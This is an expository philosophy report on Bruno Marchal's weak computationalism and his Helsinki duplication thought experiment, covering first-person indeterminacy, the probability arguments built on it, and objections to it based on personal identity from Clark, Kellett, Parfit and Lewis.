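# Weak computationalism and the Helsinki duplication: does surviving a copier show that a mind is a computation?

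## What does weak computationalism claim?

Weak computationalism is the assumption that a person's mind would continue in a digital replacement for the brain, provided that the replacement copies the brain in enough detail. How much detail is enough remains open. The assumption comes from Bruno Marchal, a researcher at the University of Brussels, who made it the starting point of a long argument about personal identity, probability and eventually physics. One step of that argument is a thought experiment in which a machine scans and destroys a traveller in Helsinki, and two other machines rebuild him from the scan, one in Washington and one in Moscow. Whether this story gives a reason to believe that minds are computations depends on how much the assumption already includes.

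Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, introduces the assumption as the act of faith a patient makes when she accepts a doctor's offer of a digital brain. Before accepting, she will want to know what the device copies. The simplest version might copy neurons, using a program that tracks which cells connect to which, how strongly, and when each one fires. That leaves out most of the chemistry inside the cells, and she may suspect that her moods depend on it. A more detailed version tracks molecules, and the most detailed tracks every particle in her skull. That last version will never be available in hospitals, but for Marchal's purposes it is enough that it is possible in principle.

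Simulating the brain in finer detail is safer, because a program that gets every molecule right also gets the firing of the neurons right. If the neuron model would have preserved her mind, the molecular one will too. Marchal calls the level of detail that preserves the mind the "substitution level". The engineers can implement anything below that level however they like.

Marchal's answer is that nobody can know which model the patient should accept. The doctor has to bet on a level, and the patient has to bet that the doctor is right. Marchal draws on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, by which a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency. He reports a consensus among logicians that, by a similar route, a consistent machine cannot know which machine it is. This result concerns what a machine can prove, and it would take further argument to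 show what a patient may reasonably believe after a thousand successful operations. Those operations are also limited as evidence, because a device that correctly reproduces a patient's behaviour will report that it feels fine whether or not it does.

### Computation, brains and matter

A computation is a process that turns an input into an output by following explicit rules one step at a time. Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, the Turing machine, has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. A rule has the form "in state 4, on reading a 1, write a 0, move one square left and go into state 7". At any moment, the machine's whole condition (its rules, the marked part of the tape, the position of the head and the current state) can be written as a finite string of symbols. Anyone with that string can restart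 the machine from where it stopped, in one place or in two.

Other logicians of the time formalised calculation quite differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, they were surprised to find that all the formalisms covered exactly the same functions. Church's thesis, named after Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by a fixed procedure. Any universal machine, meaning one that can run any program, can imitate any other exactly if it has enough time and memory, so the patient need not ask about the make of the computer.

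Church's thesis is about procedures and gives no reason to think that a brain follows one. Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software?*, traces how people came to confuse the two ideas. In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that a suitable neural network could realise anything that one can describe completely and unambiguously in words. This is far more than the thesis supports, and a line of bad arguments that the mind is computational followed. The doctor needs a claim about physics, namely that a Turing machine can simulate the relevant workings of a brain as accurately as one likes. The general version, for all physical systems, is called the Physical Church-Turing thesis. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on machine consciousness, distinguish it strictly from the mathematical thesis and treat its application to the brain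 as an open empirical question.

A Turing machine is a mathematical object, so something physical has to run it. The relation between the physical system and the abstract computation is called implementation. The philosopher Schweizer points out that electronic circuits can implement the same machine as a human being who works through the instructions by hand. The two have nothing physical in common that would explain this, but they share a structure that appears only at a higher level of description.

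Physicalism is the view that the physical facts determine all the facts about the mind. Philosophers state this more precisely using the term supervenience. A supervenes on B if there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. For example, the picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels because it cannot change unless at least one pixel changes. Physicalists hold that the mind supervenes on the physical, and Chandaria and colleagues stress that this relation must hold in every possible world, not only under the actual laws of nature.

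It follows that an atom-for-atom duplicate of the patient, in duplicate surroundings, would have a mind just like hers. But the doctor is offering a computer that executes a description of her atoms or neurons, and a computer differs physically from a brain in almost every respect. Supervenience leaves open whether things that differ so much physically also differ mentally, so a physicalist can say yes or no to the doctor. Some say no because they think that consciousness depends on physical features of the brain beyond any computation it runs.

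The usual reason for saying yes is functionalism, the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role: what brings it about, what behaviour it leads to, and how it affects other mental states. Chandaria and colleagues compare a heart, which counts as a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. But a functionalist can consistently refuse the doctor's offer of a digital brain. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel separates three positions that people tend to merge. A bare functionalist may insist that some of the causal relations that matter to a mind are not computational, and may also require concrete effects in the world, such as real screams for real pain. A computational functionalist holds that the right computational structure is sufficient, whatever the concrete inputs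 and outputs. A digital computational functionalist adds that the computation is digital, like a Turing machine's. Piccinini also separates computationalism from functionalism, since a computational theory of the mind can be combined with a metaphysics that is not functionalist.

### Marchal's definition

Marchal's full assumption, which he abbreviates to "comp", joins three claims.

- The "yes doctor" hypothesis: there is a level of description of my parts such that, if someone replaced them at that level with functionally correct digital ones, I would not be aware of any change in my experience.
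- Church's thesis, as above.
- Arithmetical realism: statements about numbers, such as "1+1=2" or "this program eventually stops", are true or false independently of human beings and of the physical universe.

Marchal takes care to distinguish arithmetical realism from the much stronger doctrine that only numbers exist.

An earlier posting to an internet discussion list, Marchal (2000), in *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, compresses all this into a formula:

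COMP = ∃n SURV-SUBST(n) + CT + AR

The first term is "there is an n such that I survive a substitution at level n". CT stands for Church's thesis and AR for arithmetical realism.

In the 2000 wording of the "yes doctor" part, the test is that the patient survives, while in the 2004 wording it is that the patient notices no change. A patient who dies during the operation also notices no change, so the later wording works only if somebody is still there to do the noticing and that person is the patient. The word "survive" makes this explicit. Marchal admits that he relies here on a minimum of everyday psychology, the kind that anyone uses in deciding whether to accept a graft.

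An artificial neuron is "functionally correct" only if it would also respond as the original would have to inputs it never receives. One that just happened to fire at the right moments today would not qualify.

The phrase "my parts" can cover more than the brain. Some philosophers, called externalists, think that a person's surroundings play a direct role in her mental life, so a perfect copy of the brain alone would leave out some of the mind. Marchal responds by defining a person's generalised brain as whatever portion of the universe one has to emulate in order to emulate her consciousness. The body, the room and the street outside each belong to it if they matter to her consciousness. In 2004 he allows it to be the whole Milky Way, or even the entire universe, provided that a Turing machine could simulate the universe perfectly.

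This makes the assumption very hard to refute. It also makes it useless to the patient in the extreme case where the generalised brain is the whole galaxy, because a doctor could not replace it and a scanner in Helsinki could not copy it. Marchal saw this, and in the 2000 posting he adds a separate assumption, NEURO, for the early steps of his argument. Under NEURO, the generalised brain is the ordinary brain in the skull, and a description at roughly the level of molecules is good enough. He drops NEURO later, once he thinks the argument can do without it.

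Chandaria and colleagues ask at which grain of description consciousness supervenes on a system's organisation, which is closely related to the doctor's question. Their five candidates range from outward behaviour to the organism together with its environment, so they also cover the externalist's worry. Marchal needs a substitution level, meaning a level at which a *digital* copy preserves the mind, and finding the right grain would not show that one exists. Chandaria and colleagues' scheme also allows for theories on which consciousness requires the right material as well as the right organisation. On such a theory, we could know exactly which details of the brain's organisation matter, and a computer that reproduced all of them might still have no experience.

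The Helsinki duplication needs only some of these assumptions. It requires a substitution level and NEURO, or something like it, so that what has to be copied fits into the scanner. Marchal also assumes that computations running in separate places do not interfere with one another, so whatever happens in Moscow makes no difference to whether the traveller survives in Washington. Church's thesis does little here except give "digital" a definite meaning, and arithmetical realism is not needed at all. Marchal needs both later, when he introduces the universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program by executing a few steps of each in turn, and argues that the laws of physics must follow from arithmetic. Someone who thinks numbers are a human invention can reject that conclusion, but doing so does not settle what to tell the traveller in Helsinki.

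### In what sense is it weak?

Marchal (2005), in the mailing-list reply *Computationalism vs. Comp*, says that his assumption is weaker than every precise functionalist thesis in the literature. In logic, one claim is weaker than another if it follows from the other but not the other way round. "I would survive a replacement at the level of neurons" implies "there is some level at which I would survive", but the second does not imply the first. A functionalist who names a level therefore makes a stronger claim than Marchal, whose assumption covers that claim as a special case.

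Marchal then declares functionalism inconsistent. He argues that functionalists believe in a level that one can know, that their view implies his assumption, and that his assumption implies that nobody can know the level. This conclusion is too hasty, because a functionalist who says "neurons" and happens to be right has stated a truth, even if nobody could ever establish it. Marchal more or less grants this in the same message, where he allows that a functionalist theory can be correct by betting on the right level, so his objection is that functionalists are overconfident.

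Weak computationalism is hard to deny, because anyone who rejects it has to say no to the doctor at every level, down to the particles. One way to do so is to argue that the brain uses physics that no Turing machine can simulate. Marchal cites Roger Penrose's theory, which ties consciousness to gravitation, as the only one he knows that clearly has this consequence. Ordinary quantum mechanics is not enough, since a classical computer can simulate a quantum system, though it may do so extremely slowly. Marchal doubts that the brain is a quantum computer, but his assumption allows for it. The other way is to accept that the simulation could be perfect but deny that any simulation has what consciousness requires.

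Several authors use "weak computationalism" in other senses. Bach and Verdicchio, in *What kind of machine is the mind?*, use it for the view that minds are physical machines that computational models can describe in terms of information processing. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, uses it for a rule of method: scientists have to explain cognition in computational terms, whether or not a mind really is a computer. The blogger Wyrd Smythe (2020), in *Strong Computationalism*, uses it for the idea that a conventional computer can simulate a brain or a mind. This is close to what Searle (2002) calls Weak AI, the view that a computer can simulate the processes in the brain.

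Every claim that Bach and Verdicchio, Fitz and Searle label "weak" can be true while Marchal's assumption is false. Suppose that a hospital runs a molecular simulation of a patient's brain which predicts every word she will say, and that the neuroscientists who built it have an excellent, fully computational theory of how she remembers and decides. Suppose also that consciousness requires living tissue. Then all the weak claims hold of her: a computer can simulate her brain, her mind is a physical machine with a good computational description, and the successful theory of her cognition is computational. But she would not survive the replacement of her brain with a digital one at any level of detail, which contradicts Marchal's assumption.

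The opposite mismatch is also possible. Perhaps only a particle-by-particle copy would preserve her, and perhaps no coarser description, in terms of codes or stored representations, explains what her brain does. The most detailed copier would then work, but the informative description in terms of information processing that Bach and Verdicchio have in mind might not exist.

From here on, this report uses "weak computationalism" only in Marchal's sense, the claim that there is some level of description at which a correct digital replacement would preserve a person's mind. This definition includes Church's thesis, to fix the meaning of "digital", but not arithmetical realism.

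### Simulating a brain, being conscious, being the same person

In saying yes, the patient relies on three claims that are easy to confuse: that a computer can simulate her brain, that the simulation would be conscious, and that it would be her.

The simulation claim concerns physics and engineering. Chandaria and colleagues separate the question of whether the brain's relevant dynamics are computable in principle from the question of whether any machine we could actually build could perform the computation. Marchal's argument requires only that the dynamics be computable in principle, but a hospital would also need a machine that could perform the computation.

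The consciousness claim goes further, and Searle is its best-known opponent. Schwitzgebel repeats the standard illustration, that a computational model of a hurricane gets nobody wet. Smythe's post shows how easy it is to miss the difference between the two claims. He defines his weak view as the idea that a computer can simulate a brain or mind, but then treats its truth as depending on whether a coherent consciousness would appear. He suggests that an accurate simulation might only "animate the meat", with simulated blood flowing and simulated cells living but the mind in a deep coma. On the other side, David Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, defends what he calls computational sufficiency, the thesis that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind.

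Weak computationalism leaves open how detailed a simulation must be to preserve a mind. The essay *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* distinguishes two versions of the claim about consciousness. In the "theoretical" version, a simulation of the brain's physics that is perfect down to the atoms would have the same experience as the brain. In the "practical" version, a coarser simulation on a classical computer would be enough. A companion essay, *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, notes that people who hope to upload their minds need the practical version, because nobody expects to run them atom by atom. Weak computationalism would be true even if only the atomic simulation preserved the mind, so someone could accept it and still expect every attempt at uploading to fail.

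In *A version of computationalism*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) defines computationalism as the view that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a human being would behave like the person and have mental states analogous to the person's. The survival claim goes further, because nothing in this definition implies that the simulation would *be* the person. A patient could accept the definition and still refuse the doctor's offer, on the grounds that a conscious stranger with her memories would wake up in the ward and she would not.

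Marchal ranks three claims by strength. The weakest is that programs can behave as if they were conscious, a stronger one is that programs can be conscious, and the strongest is his own assumption, that I can survive as a program. If I survive as a program, then at least one program is conscious, but programs might be conscious without any of them being a continuation of me. His assumption is weak compared with other functionalist theses because it names no level, but it is stronger than the other two claims because it includes survival. Marchal assumes survival before the Helsinki journey starts, and the traveller relies on that assumption when he steps into the scanner.

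## What happens in the Helsinki duplication?

Marchal (2023), in *The Amoeba's Secret*, traces the case to 1963, when he was eight and asked how long an amoeba lives while giving a talk on microbes at his school in Brussels. A well-fed amoeba splits in two instead of dying. If it survives one split, it presumably survives them all and lives forever. But each of the two new amoebas has an equal claim to be the old one, and Marchal could not see how either would convince the other that it was the original.

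By 1980 Marchal had replaced the amoeba with a person. His diary of that year describes a machine that scans a traveller in fine detail, destroys him and rebuilds him somewhere else. He spent about a year asking his friends at the Café Beppino whether they would get in, which annoyed some of them. He soon came across much the same idea in *The Mind's I*, an anthology by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, and found this discouraging.

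Marchal published on the subject from 1988 onwards and defended a doctoral thesis on it in France in 1998. His January 2000 posting to the Everything List, an internet forum, sets out the argument in fifteen short steps, and his 2004 paper does so in eight. The cities vary between versions, but this does not affect the argument. In the 2004 paper, Helsinki is only the destination of a single teleportation from Brussels, and the duplication also starts in Brussels. In the memoir, the duplication starts in Paris. In later discussion on the Everything List, the traveller sets out from Helsinki.

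### A journey with two diaries

The traveller takes a diary into the scanning booth, so the machine destroys and rebuilds it along with him. An observer who stays outside keeps her own diary. Marchal defines the first-person description as what the traveller writes and the third-person description as what the observer writes. This lets him separate the two points of view without a theory of consciousness, since anybody can read a diary. But a copy with no inner life would write the same entries, so anyone who reads them as reports of the traveller's experience relies on weak computationalism.

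The 2004 paper starts with the simplest journey. A machine in Helsinki scans the traveller at or below the substitution level and destroys his body. It sends the scan by radio to Washington, where a second machine rebuilds him from local material. He writes, "I pressed the button in Helsinki, and now I am in Washington." Apart from the pronouns, the observer's account agrees with his: he disappeared in Helsinki and walked out of a booth in Washington.

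This step follows from weak computationalism and the assumption that everything that matters fits into the scanner. In Marchal's posting it follows directly from the artificial brain, since the patient agreed to the new brain without specifying how far from the old one the doctor had to build it. A reader who thinks that the machine kills the traveller and makes a lookalike should therefore reject the argument at this step. Marchal describes this first journey as only a restatement of the hypothesis.

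In the second journey the scan reaches Washington, but the staff leave it in storage for a year before they rebuild anyone. The traveller writes exactly what he wrote before. The observer writes that the traveller vanished, that nothing happened for twelve months, and that he then stepped out in good health, apparently unaware of the wait.

The rebuilt traveller's state depends on the scan, which does not change while it is stored. He has no sensation of waiting because no process was running that could have produced one. His wristwatch doesn't show the delay either, because the machine rebuilds it with the hands where they stood in Helsinki. The booth must also have no windows. His diary and the observer's differ by a year until he goes outside, sees a newspaper and can add the date.

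### Two arrivals

The third journey is the duplication. The machine in Helsinki destroys the traveller as before but sends the scan to both Washington and Moscow, where machines rebuild him at the same moment.

Marchal's posting leads up to this with a story about a traveller who teleports from the centre of the galaxy to its edge. A star explodes at the opposite edge, too far away to affect the computation that now constitutes his mind, so if he would have survived without the explosion, he survives with it. The posting then replaces the exploding star with a second booth, in which a machine rebuilds him from the same scan. This rebuilding is also a distant event, so he still survives at the first edge, and by the same reasoning he survives at the second.

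This argument relies on Marchal's assumption that separate computations do not interfere, which few people would dispute. It also relies on a premise from weak computationalism, that a correct replacement is all the traveller needs to survive. Some philosophers would reject this second premise because they think nobody can survive as two people. For them, whether the man in Washington is the traveller depends partly on whether there is also a man in Moscow, even though the man in Moscow doesn't affect anything in Washington. Marchal's traveller, however, has already agreed to the doctor's replacement without asking whether there would be another copy.

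There is also a physical objection, since the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. King (2004), in *duplicatability or copying is problematic*, asked Marchal whether his thesis could survive without copying. According to Marchal's 2004 paper, copying is possible if weak computationalism is true, because the scan then describes the state of a Turing machine, and anyone can copy that description as often as they like. This holds even if the Turing machine is simulating a quantum system.

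The answer deals with copying the scan but does not explain how the scanner obtains it. If the traveller's mind depended on the exact quantum state of his living brain, no scanner could read that state in full, and the journey could not begin. The Helsinki case therefore needs a substitution level coarse enough for a machine to measure. Marchal's assumption NEURO, with its molecular level, is meant to provide one.

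After the duplication there are three diaries. The two travellers' diaries are identical up to the moment when the traveller presses the button, and the observer's records the same events in her own words. Then one traveller writes, "I opened the door and I am in Washington." The other writes, "I opened the door and I am in Moscow." The observer writes that one man went in and two came out, one in each city.

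### Why the traveller cannot predict his city

Before the traveller presses the button, somebody asks him where he will be afterwards. He can answer as the observer would. In Marchal's version, he might correctly tell people who want to telephone him that they can reach him in both cities. Marchal then asks him more narrowly where he will feel himself to be, or what he will find written in his diary.

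He knows he will not find "I am in both Washington and Moscow", because neither traveller writes that. The one in Washington may believe that he has a double in Moscow, but only as he believes other things he has heard about distant places, and he would need a phone call to confirm it. In the 2001 paper that King's post reproduces, Marchal calls this merely intellectual knowledge of the double and contrasts it with the personal knowledge each man has of his own city.

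The traveller also cannot rule out either city. Marchal treats him here as a set of beliefs to which the journey adds one more. Both "I have arrived in Washington" and "I have arrived in Moscow" are consistent with everything he believed in Helsinki. He has already accepted that he survives each reconstruction. If he predicts Washington, the man in Moscow will read the prediction and find it wrong. Since the two scans are identical, he has no grounds for discounting the man in Moscow.

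The traveller cannot predict with certainty which city he will find himself in, although the observer can predict everything that will happen. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy. It would remain even if the traveller knew the position of every molecule in all three booths and the complete program of every machine. The weather, by contrast, is unpredictable because small errors in our measurements grow into large ones.

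There are things that he can predict. In later versions of the story, the staff in both cities greet each arrival with a cup of coffee. The traveller in Helsinki can write "I will drink a cup of coffee" and be sure of it, because both men will read the sentence with a cup in their hands. The test is that a prediction counts as certain only if every copy confirms it. Five candidates have come up in these discussions:

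- "I will die" fails in both cities, if weak computationalism is true.
- "I will be in Washington" fails in Moscow.
- "I will be in Moscow" fails in Washington.
- "I will be in both cities at once, tasting both coffees" fails in both.
- "I will be in one of the two cities, and not in the other" succeeds in both.

The man in Helsinki can be certain that he will get coffee and see only one city, but he doesn't know whether the coffee will be Russian or American.

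Marchal then uses a symmetry argument to calculate the traveller's chances. If the engineers swapped the two addresses, so that the signal meant for Washington went to Moscow and vice versa, the traveller could not notice the swap, and it would change nothing about his situation. The chance of Washington must therefore equal the chance of Moscow. If the two chances add up to 1, each is 1/2.

This argument gives the size of the chance only if there is a chance, and critics deny that the traveller in Helsinki is uncertain about anything. Marchal puts little weight on the number. He says he uses a probability to keep things simple and that some other measure of credibility might do as well. The rest of his argument depends on the traveller's uncertainty, however one measures it, staying the same when the engineers change things the traveller cannot detect.

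The philosopher Adam Elga defends a similar principle with a story that *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) retells. Dr. Evil, safe in his base on the Moon, is threatening to destroy the Earth. Earth's defenders write to him that they have made a duplicate of him, who is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message, and that they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate.

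The traveller is in the same position for a few seconds, after the machines have rebuilt him and before he opens the door. There are then two men in identical booths, and neither knows which city he is in. Under Elga's principle, each should give each city a probability of 1/2. Marchal's question is about an earlier moment, when there is only one man and he knows he is in Helsinki. The similar question in the 2024 paper is what a woman called Freya should believe, before her duplication, about whether "she" will next see a green room or a blue one. To apply the 1/2 to these earlier questions, one has to assume that a person's expectations before duplication should match their uncertainty afterwards.

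### A delay in one city only

The symmetry argument seems to depend on the two machines doing the same thing at the same time. But in the fourth journey, the machine in Washington rebuilds the traveller at once, while the staff in Moscow keep their copy of the scan for a year before rebuilding him.

For a year, the observer's diary records only one traveller, in Washington, and she might well conclude that he simply went there. But the travellers write just what they wrote after the ordinary duplication. The man in Moscow comes out a year late and does not know it until someone tells him because, as in the delayed single journey, a rebuilt traveller cannot detect time spent in storage. Marchal argues that if the delay changes neither traveller's diary, it cannot change what the traveller should expect, so anyone who said 1/2 before must say 1/2 again.

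Oddly, this means that the chance the traveller should give to arriving in Washington can depend on a later decision in Moscow. Suppose that the technician there will decide next year whether to rebuild him or wipe the scan. If she wipes it, he arrives only in Washington and could have been certain of doing so. If she rebuilds him, the chance of Washington was 1/2. The man in Washington survives either way, and he arrives long before she decides. Marchal accepts this and concludes that, in general, survival does not depend on distant events but the traveller's expectations do. A traveller who does not know what the technician will do can only average over the possibilities. If he thinks her two choices are equally likely, he should put the chance of Washington at 3/4.

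### Copying that leaves the original alive

In the last of the five journeys, the machine in Helsinki scans the traveller without harming him and sends the scan to Washington. He presses the button, nothing seems to happen, and he writes, "I am still in Helsinki." In Washington, a man with the same diary writes, "It worked, I am in Washington." The observer writes that the traveller walked out of the booth he had walked into, and that a second man appeared in Washington.

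Most people would say that the traveller should expect to stay where he is, because he has only had a very detailed picture taken. Marchal puts the chance that the traveller will find himself in Washington at 1/2, as in the ordinary duplication, and admits that this is counterintuitive.

Marchal treats the fifth journey as a special case of the fourth. If the machine did destroy the traveller in Helsinki and rebuilt him on the same spot with no delay, while another machine rebuilt him in Washington, this would be a duplication with arrivals in Helsinki and Washington, so the chance of each would be 1/2. Marchal then claims that, under computationalism, leaving someone alone is equivalent to destroying him and instantly rebuilding him in place, since no diary could record the difference.

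A careful opponent would object to the equivalence. Marchal is arguing against a version of Robert Nozick's theory of personal identity, on which a later person is me if he continues me more closely than anyone else does. If closeness means continuity in space and time, the man who never left Helsinki is by far the closest continuer. Someone who holds this view can still accept the simple journey to Washington, where there is no rival in Helsinki. She can also accept that an instant rebuild would feel no different from being left alone, but insist that it breaks the continuity of the body, so the two cases differ in the respect she cares about. To answer her, Marchal needs the principle that the traveller's expectations may depend only on differences that could show up in his own diary. Weak computationalism alone implies that he survives as the man in Washington when the machine has destroyed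 his body in Helsinki, but the chance of 1/2 when his body is intact also requires this principle.

If the traveller was certain that he would stay in Helsinki, the man in Washington afterwards knows that he was wrong, but the man in Helsinki thinks he was right, and no message from Washington will change his mind. They are in the same position as the two amoebas, and Marchal concludes that none of these journeys could prove his hypothesis.

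### Ten duplications

Marchal suggests that repeating the experiment gives a second justification for the figure of 1/2, based on frequencies. Suppose that both men return to Helsinki after the first duplication and go through the machine again, and that each traveller writes in his diary the city he arrives in after each duplication. There are four travellers after the second round, eight after the third, and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, after the tenth. Each then has a diary with ten entries, and every possible sequence of ten cities appears in exactly one diary.

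The number of diaries that record Washington *k* times is 10!/(*k*!(10−*k*)!), the number of ways of choosing *k* entries out of ten:

| Times in Washington | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diaries | 1 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |

So 252 travellers have been to Washington exactly five times, and 672, about two thirds of the total, have been there four, five or six times. Only two have seen the same city at every arrival. With more rounds, most diaries come closer to an even split. After a hundred rounds, about 96 per cent record between 40 and 60 arrivals in Washington.

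These are the figures for ten tosses of a fair coin, because the list of diaries matches the list of possible results, with "Washington" for heads and "Moscow" for tails. The proportion of diaries containing any pattern equals the probability of that pattern in ten tosses. For instance, 476 of the diaries contain a run of at least four arrivals in the same city. Their owners may find such a run suspicious, but it is just as likely in ten coin tosses.

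The travellers cannot improve on guessing, either. Suppose they all agree on a rule for predicting the next city from the entries so far. Each time a traveller goes through the machine, the rule gives one city, which is right for the man who arrives there and wrong for the other. After ten rounds, 252 of the 1,024 travellers have made exactly five correct predictions, whatever the rule was. One traveller has been right all ten times and may be starting to believe that he can predict the next city, but if he goes through again, the prediction will be wrong for one of his two successors.

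One can accept this arithmetic without believing in first-person indeterminacy. By counting diaries, the traveller in Helsinki can work out what most of his successors will have written. He can treat the count as the probability of what *he* will experience only if he gives every diary equal weight, as in the symmetry argument for a single journey.

Marchal also sends whole groups through the machine together. Suppose a hundred passengers share a large booth, and two of them, Anna and Boris, bet ten euros on the destination at even odds. Anna collects from Boris in Washington, and Boris collects from Anna in Moscow. Everyone in each group agrees about where they are and who won. After many journeys, the passengers in each group can compare their records, which will look random in nearly all groups. A passenger who didn't know how the machine works would suppose that a coin toss decided each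 destination. An outside observer, who can see all the groups, knows that no coin is involved.

Marchal compares the duplication to Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, often called the many-worlds interpretation. In Everett's view, a measurement with two possible results leaves two observers, each of whom sees one result, although the equation governing the whole process is deterministic. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) also describes the indeterminacy in duplication and in quantum mechanics as strongly related. The likeness is closest when a group is duplicated together, since everyone in a laboratory agrees about what the instrument showed. But quantum mechanics often gives the two results unequal probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.1, so counting one observer for each result would give the wrong probabilities.

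## Is the traveller in Helsinki really uncertain about anything?

John Clark, a regular contributor to the Everything List, argued with Marchal for years about the journey that ends in both Washington and Moscow. Clark accepted the copying machine, and he agreed that the men who step out of the two booths are both conscious and both remember Helsinki. But he thought the question "Which city will you see?" had no answer unknown to the traveller.

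### Clark's objection

We can normally ask a man where he will be tomorrow because only one person will then remember being him today, but after the duplication two people will. Clark and Marchal agree that "the Helsinki man" means whoever remembers pressing the button in Helsinki. By that definition, the men in Washington and Moscow are both the Helsinki man, so Clark concludes that the Helsinki man will see two cities. If the name instead meant only the man exactly as he was before the duplication, he would see neither city, because that moment has passed. Clark thinks this definition is silly, since by the same reasoning everybody dies many times a second. Under either definition, though, the traveller can work out the answer before he leaves.

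Clark's best point is that even after the copying, when everybody knows all the facts, nobody can say whether the traveller's prediction came true for "him". Someone who guesses how a coin will land can look at it and find out whether she was right. But if the traveller writes "Washington" in his diary, the next day his guess is right for one man and wrong for the other, as anyone could have predicted in Helsinki. Clark asks what, in that case, the traveller did not know.

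Marchal replies that Clark is answering for the outside observer, for whom Marchal has insisted from the start that everything is determinate. But each copy would write in his diary that he sees only one city, so both would find the prediction "I will see two cities" false. Marchal accuses Clark of ignoring these reports, as if the copies had no experiences. He also challenges Clark to give a method the traveller could have used to predict his city. Clark answers that he would first need to know whose city the method is supposed to predict.

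Clark and Marchal's disagreement is partly verbal. They agree that after the duplication one man sees only Washington and the other only Moscow, and they agree on what both diaries say. They disagree about whether the traveller in Helsinki is ignorant of anything, and the diaries do not settle that. Suppose a woman posts copies of a letter to two friends, one in Washington and one in Moscow. If she writes "you are reading this in Washington", she will be wrong about one of them, but she knows where both live. Marchal could reply that the traveller, unlike the woman, expects to *be* the reader. This is a real difference, but it means that his argument needs a premise about what a person should expect when two people will remember being him.

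Elga's principle does not supply that premise. Under the principle, each of the two rebuilt men should give each city a probability of 1/2 before he opens his door. Normally, someone who knows that he will reasonably be unsure about something tomorrow, without having forgotten anything, should be unsure about it today. But each rebuilt man is unsure which of the two booths he is in, and the man in Helsinki is in neither. Clark can therefore accept Elga's principle and say that the uncertainty begins when the machines rebuild the traveller.

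### Can both men be the traveller?

Bruce Kellett, another member of the list, agreed with Clark and added an objection based on the transitivity of identity. If A is B and B is C, then A is C. So if the man in Washington is the Helsinki man, and the Helsinki man is the man in Moscow, then the man in Washington is the man in Moscow. But they are in different cities and could telephone each other.

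Kellett's solution is that neither copy is the traveller. If the machine destroys the original, two new people come into existence. If it leaves him alive, he carries on as before, and the copy is a new person who shares his memories. Marchal replied that this would make computationalism false, and Kellett readily accepted this. Marchal prefers to say that personal identity, seen from the inside, is not transitive. In his view transitivity fails only at the duplication and holds again for each man afterwards, so the old man who stayed in Moscow is still the young man who arrived there. But transitivity is part of what logicians mean by identity. If Marchal's relation lacks it, it is a different relation, and he needs to explain why the traveller should care about it.

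A less drastic view is that the traveller survives as whoever continues his mental life, provided that only one person does. The journey with a delay in Moscow is a problem for this condition. For a year the man in Washington is the only person who continues the traveller's mental life, and then the staff in Moscow build a second man. Either the man in Washington stops being the traveller at that moment, although nothing has happened to him, or he never was the traveller, because a second man would be built later.

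The philosopher Derek Parfit gave up the idea that identity is what the traveller should care about. In his simplest story, a "teletransporter" scans and destroys him on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. In the branch-line case, a newer scanner damages his heart but doesn't destroy his brain and body, and he can talk to his replica. Parfit finds it clear that this replica is somebody else. If the man on Earth pinches himself, the replica feels nothing, and the replica will live for forty years after the man on Earth dies of a heart attack.

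But the man on Mars has the same psychological relation to the man who entered the scanner whether or not the scanner destroyed him. Parfit calls this "relation R", meaning continuity of memory and character with the right kind of cause. He argues that when a person divides, that person's relation to each of the resulting people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. This relation cannot be identity, since there are two resulting people, so identity is not what matters. *What Matters in Survival*, an exposition of his view, adds that one may still say "I survive as each of them", as long as "survive" no longer implies being the same person.

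This answers Kellett only if relation R does not hold between the man in Washington and the man in Moscow. Pruss (2006), in *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, defines psychological continuity by chains of memory that can run backwards as well as forwards in time. A chain can then run from the man in Washington back to Helsinki and forward to the man in Moscow, which makes the two men continuous with each other. *Fission, sameness, and survival* raises this objection against Parfit and calls the result "interbranch survival". The obvious fix is to count only chains that run forward in time. The traveller then survives as each man, but neither man survives as the other.

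Parfit's answer supports Marchal's account of the traveller's survival but not of his uncertainty, because if there is no further fact about which of the two men is the traveller, the traveller cannot be ignorant of it.

David Lewis tried to keep the common-sense idea that identity matters. He thought of a person as a series of brief stages spread over time, much as a road is made up of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork. In the same way, on his view, two people were in the Helsinki booth all along, one whose life leads to Washington and one whose life leads to Moscow, and they shared a body and every thought until the duplication. Since they were never the same person, the case doesn't violate the transitivity of identity.

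Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, argues that the two people in the booth cannot each wonder which of them he is. He is answering an objection of Parfit's about a case in which one of the two dies soon after the division and the other lives for many years. Parfit says that the first man wanted to survive and did not, and that the other man's survival is no use to him. Lewis replies that the shared stage does the thinking for both men, so it cannot want one thing for the first and something else for the second. The word "me" in their shared thought cannot pick out either of them. They can only have a plural desire, either the weak "let at least one of us survive" or the strong "let all of us survive".

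Lewis thinks most of us would find that our desire to survive is the weak one. He imagines an insurance scheme that records a person's mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into a fresh body. The person who lives on after the recording and dies in the accident is not the one who wakes up. Anyone who would be fairly satisfied with such a policy wants at least one of the two to survive and does not insist on both.

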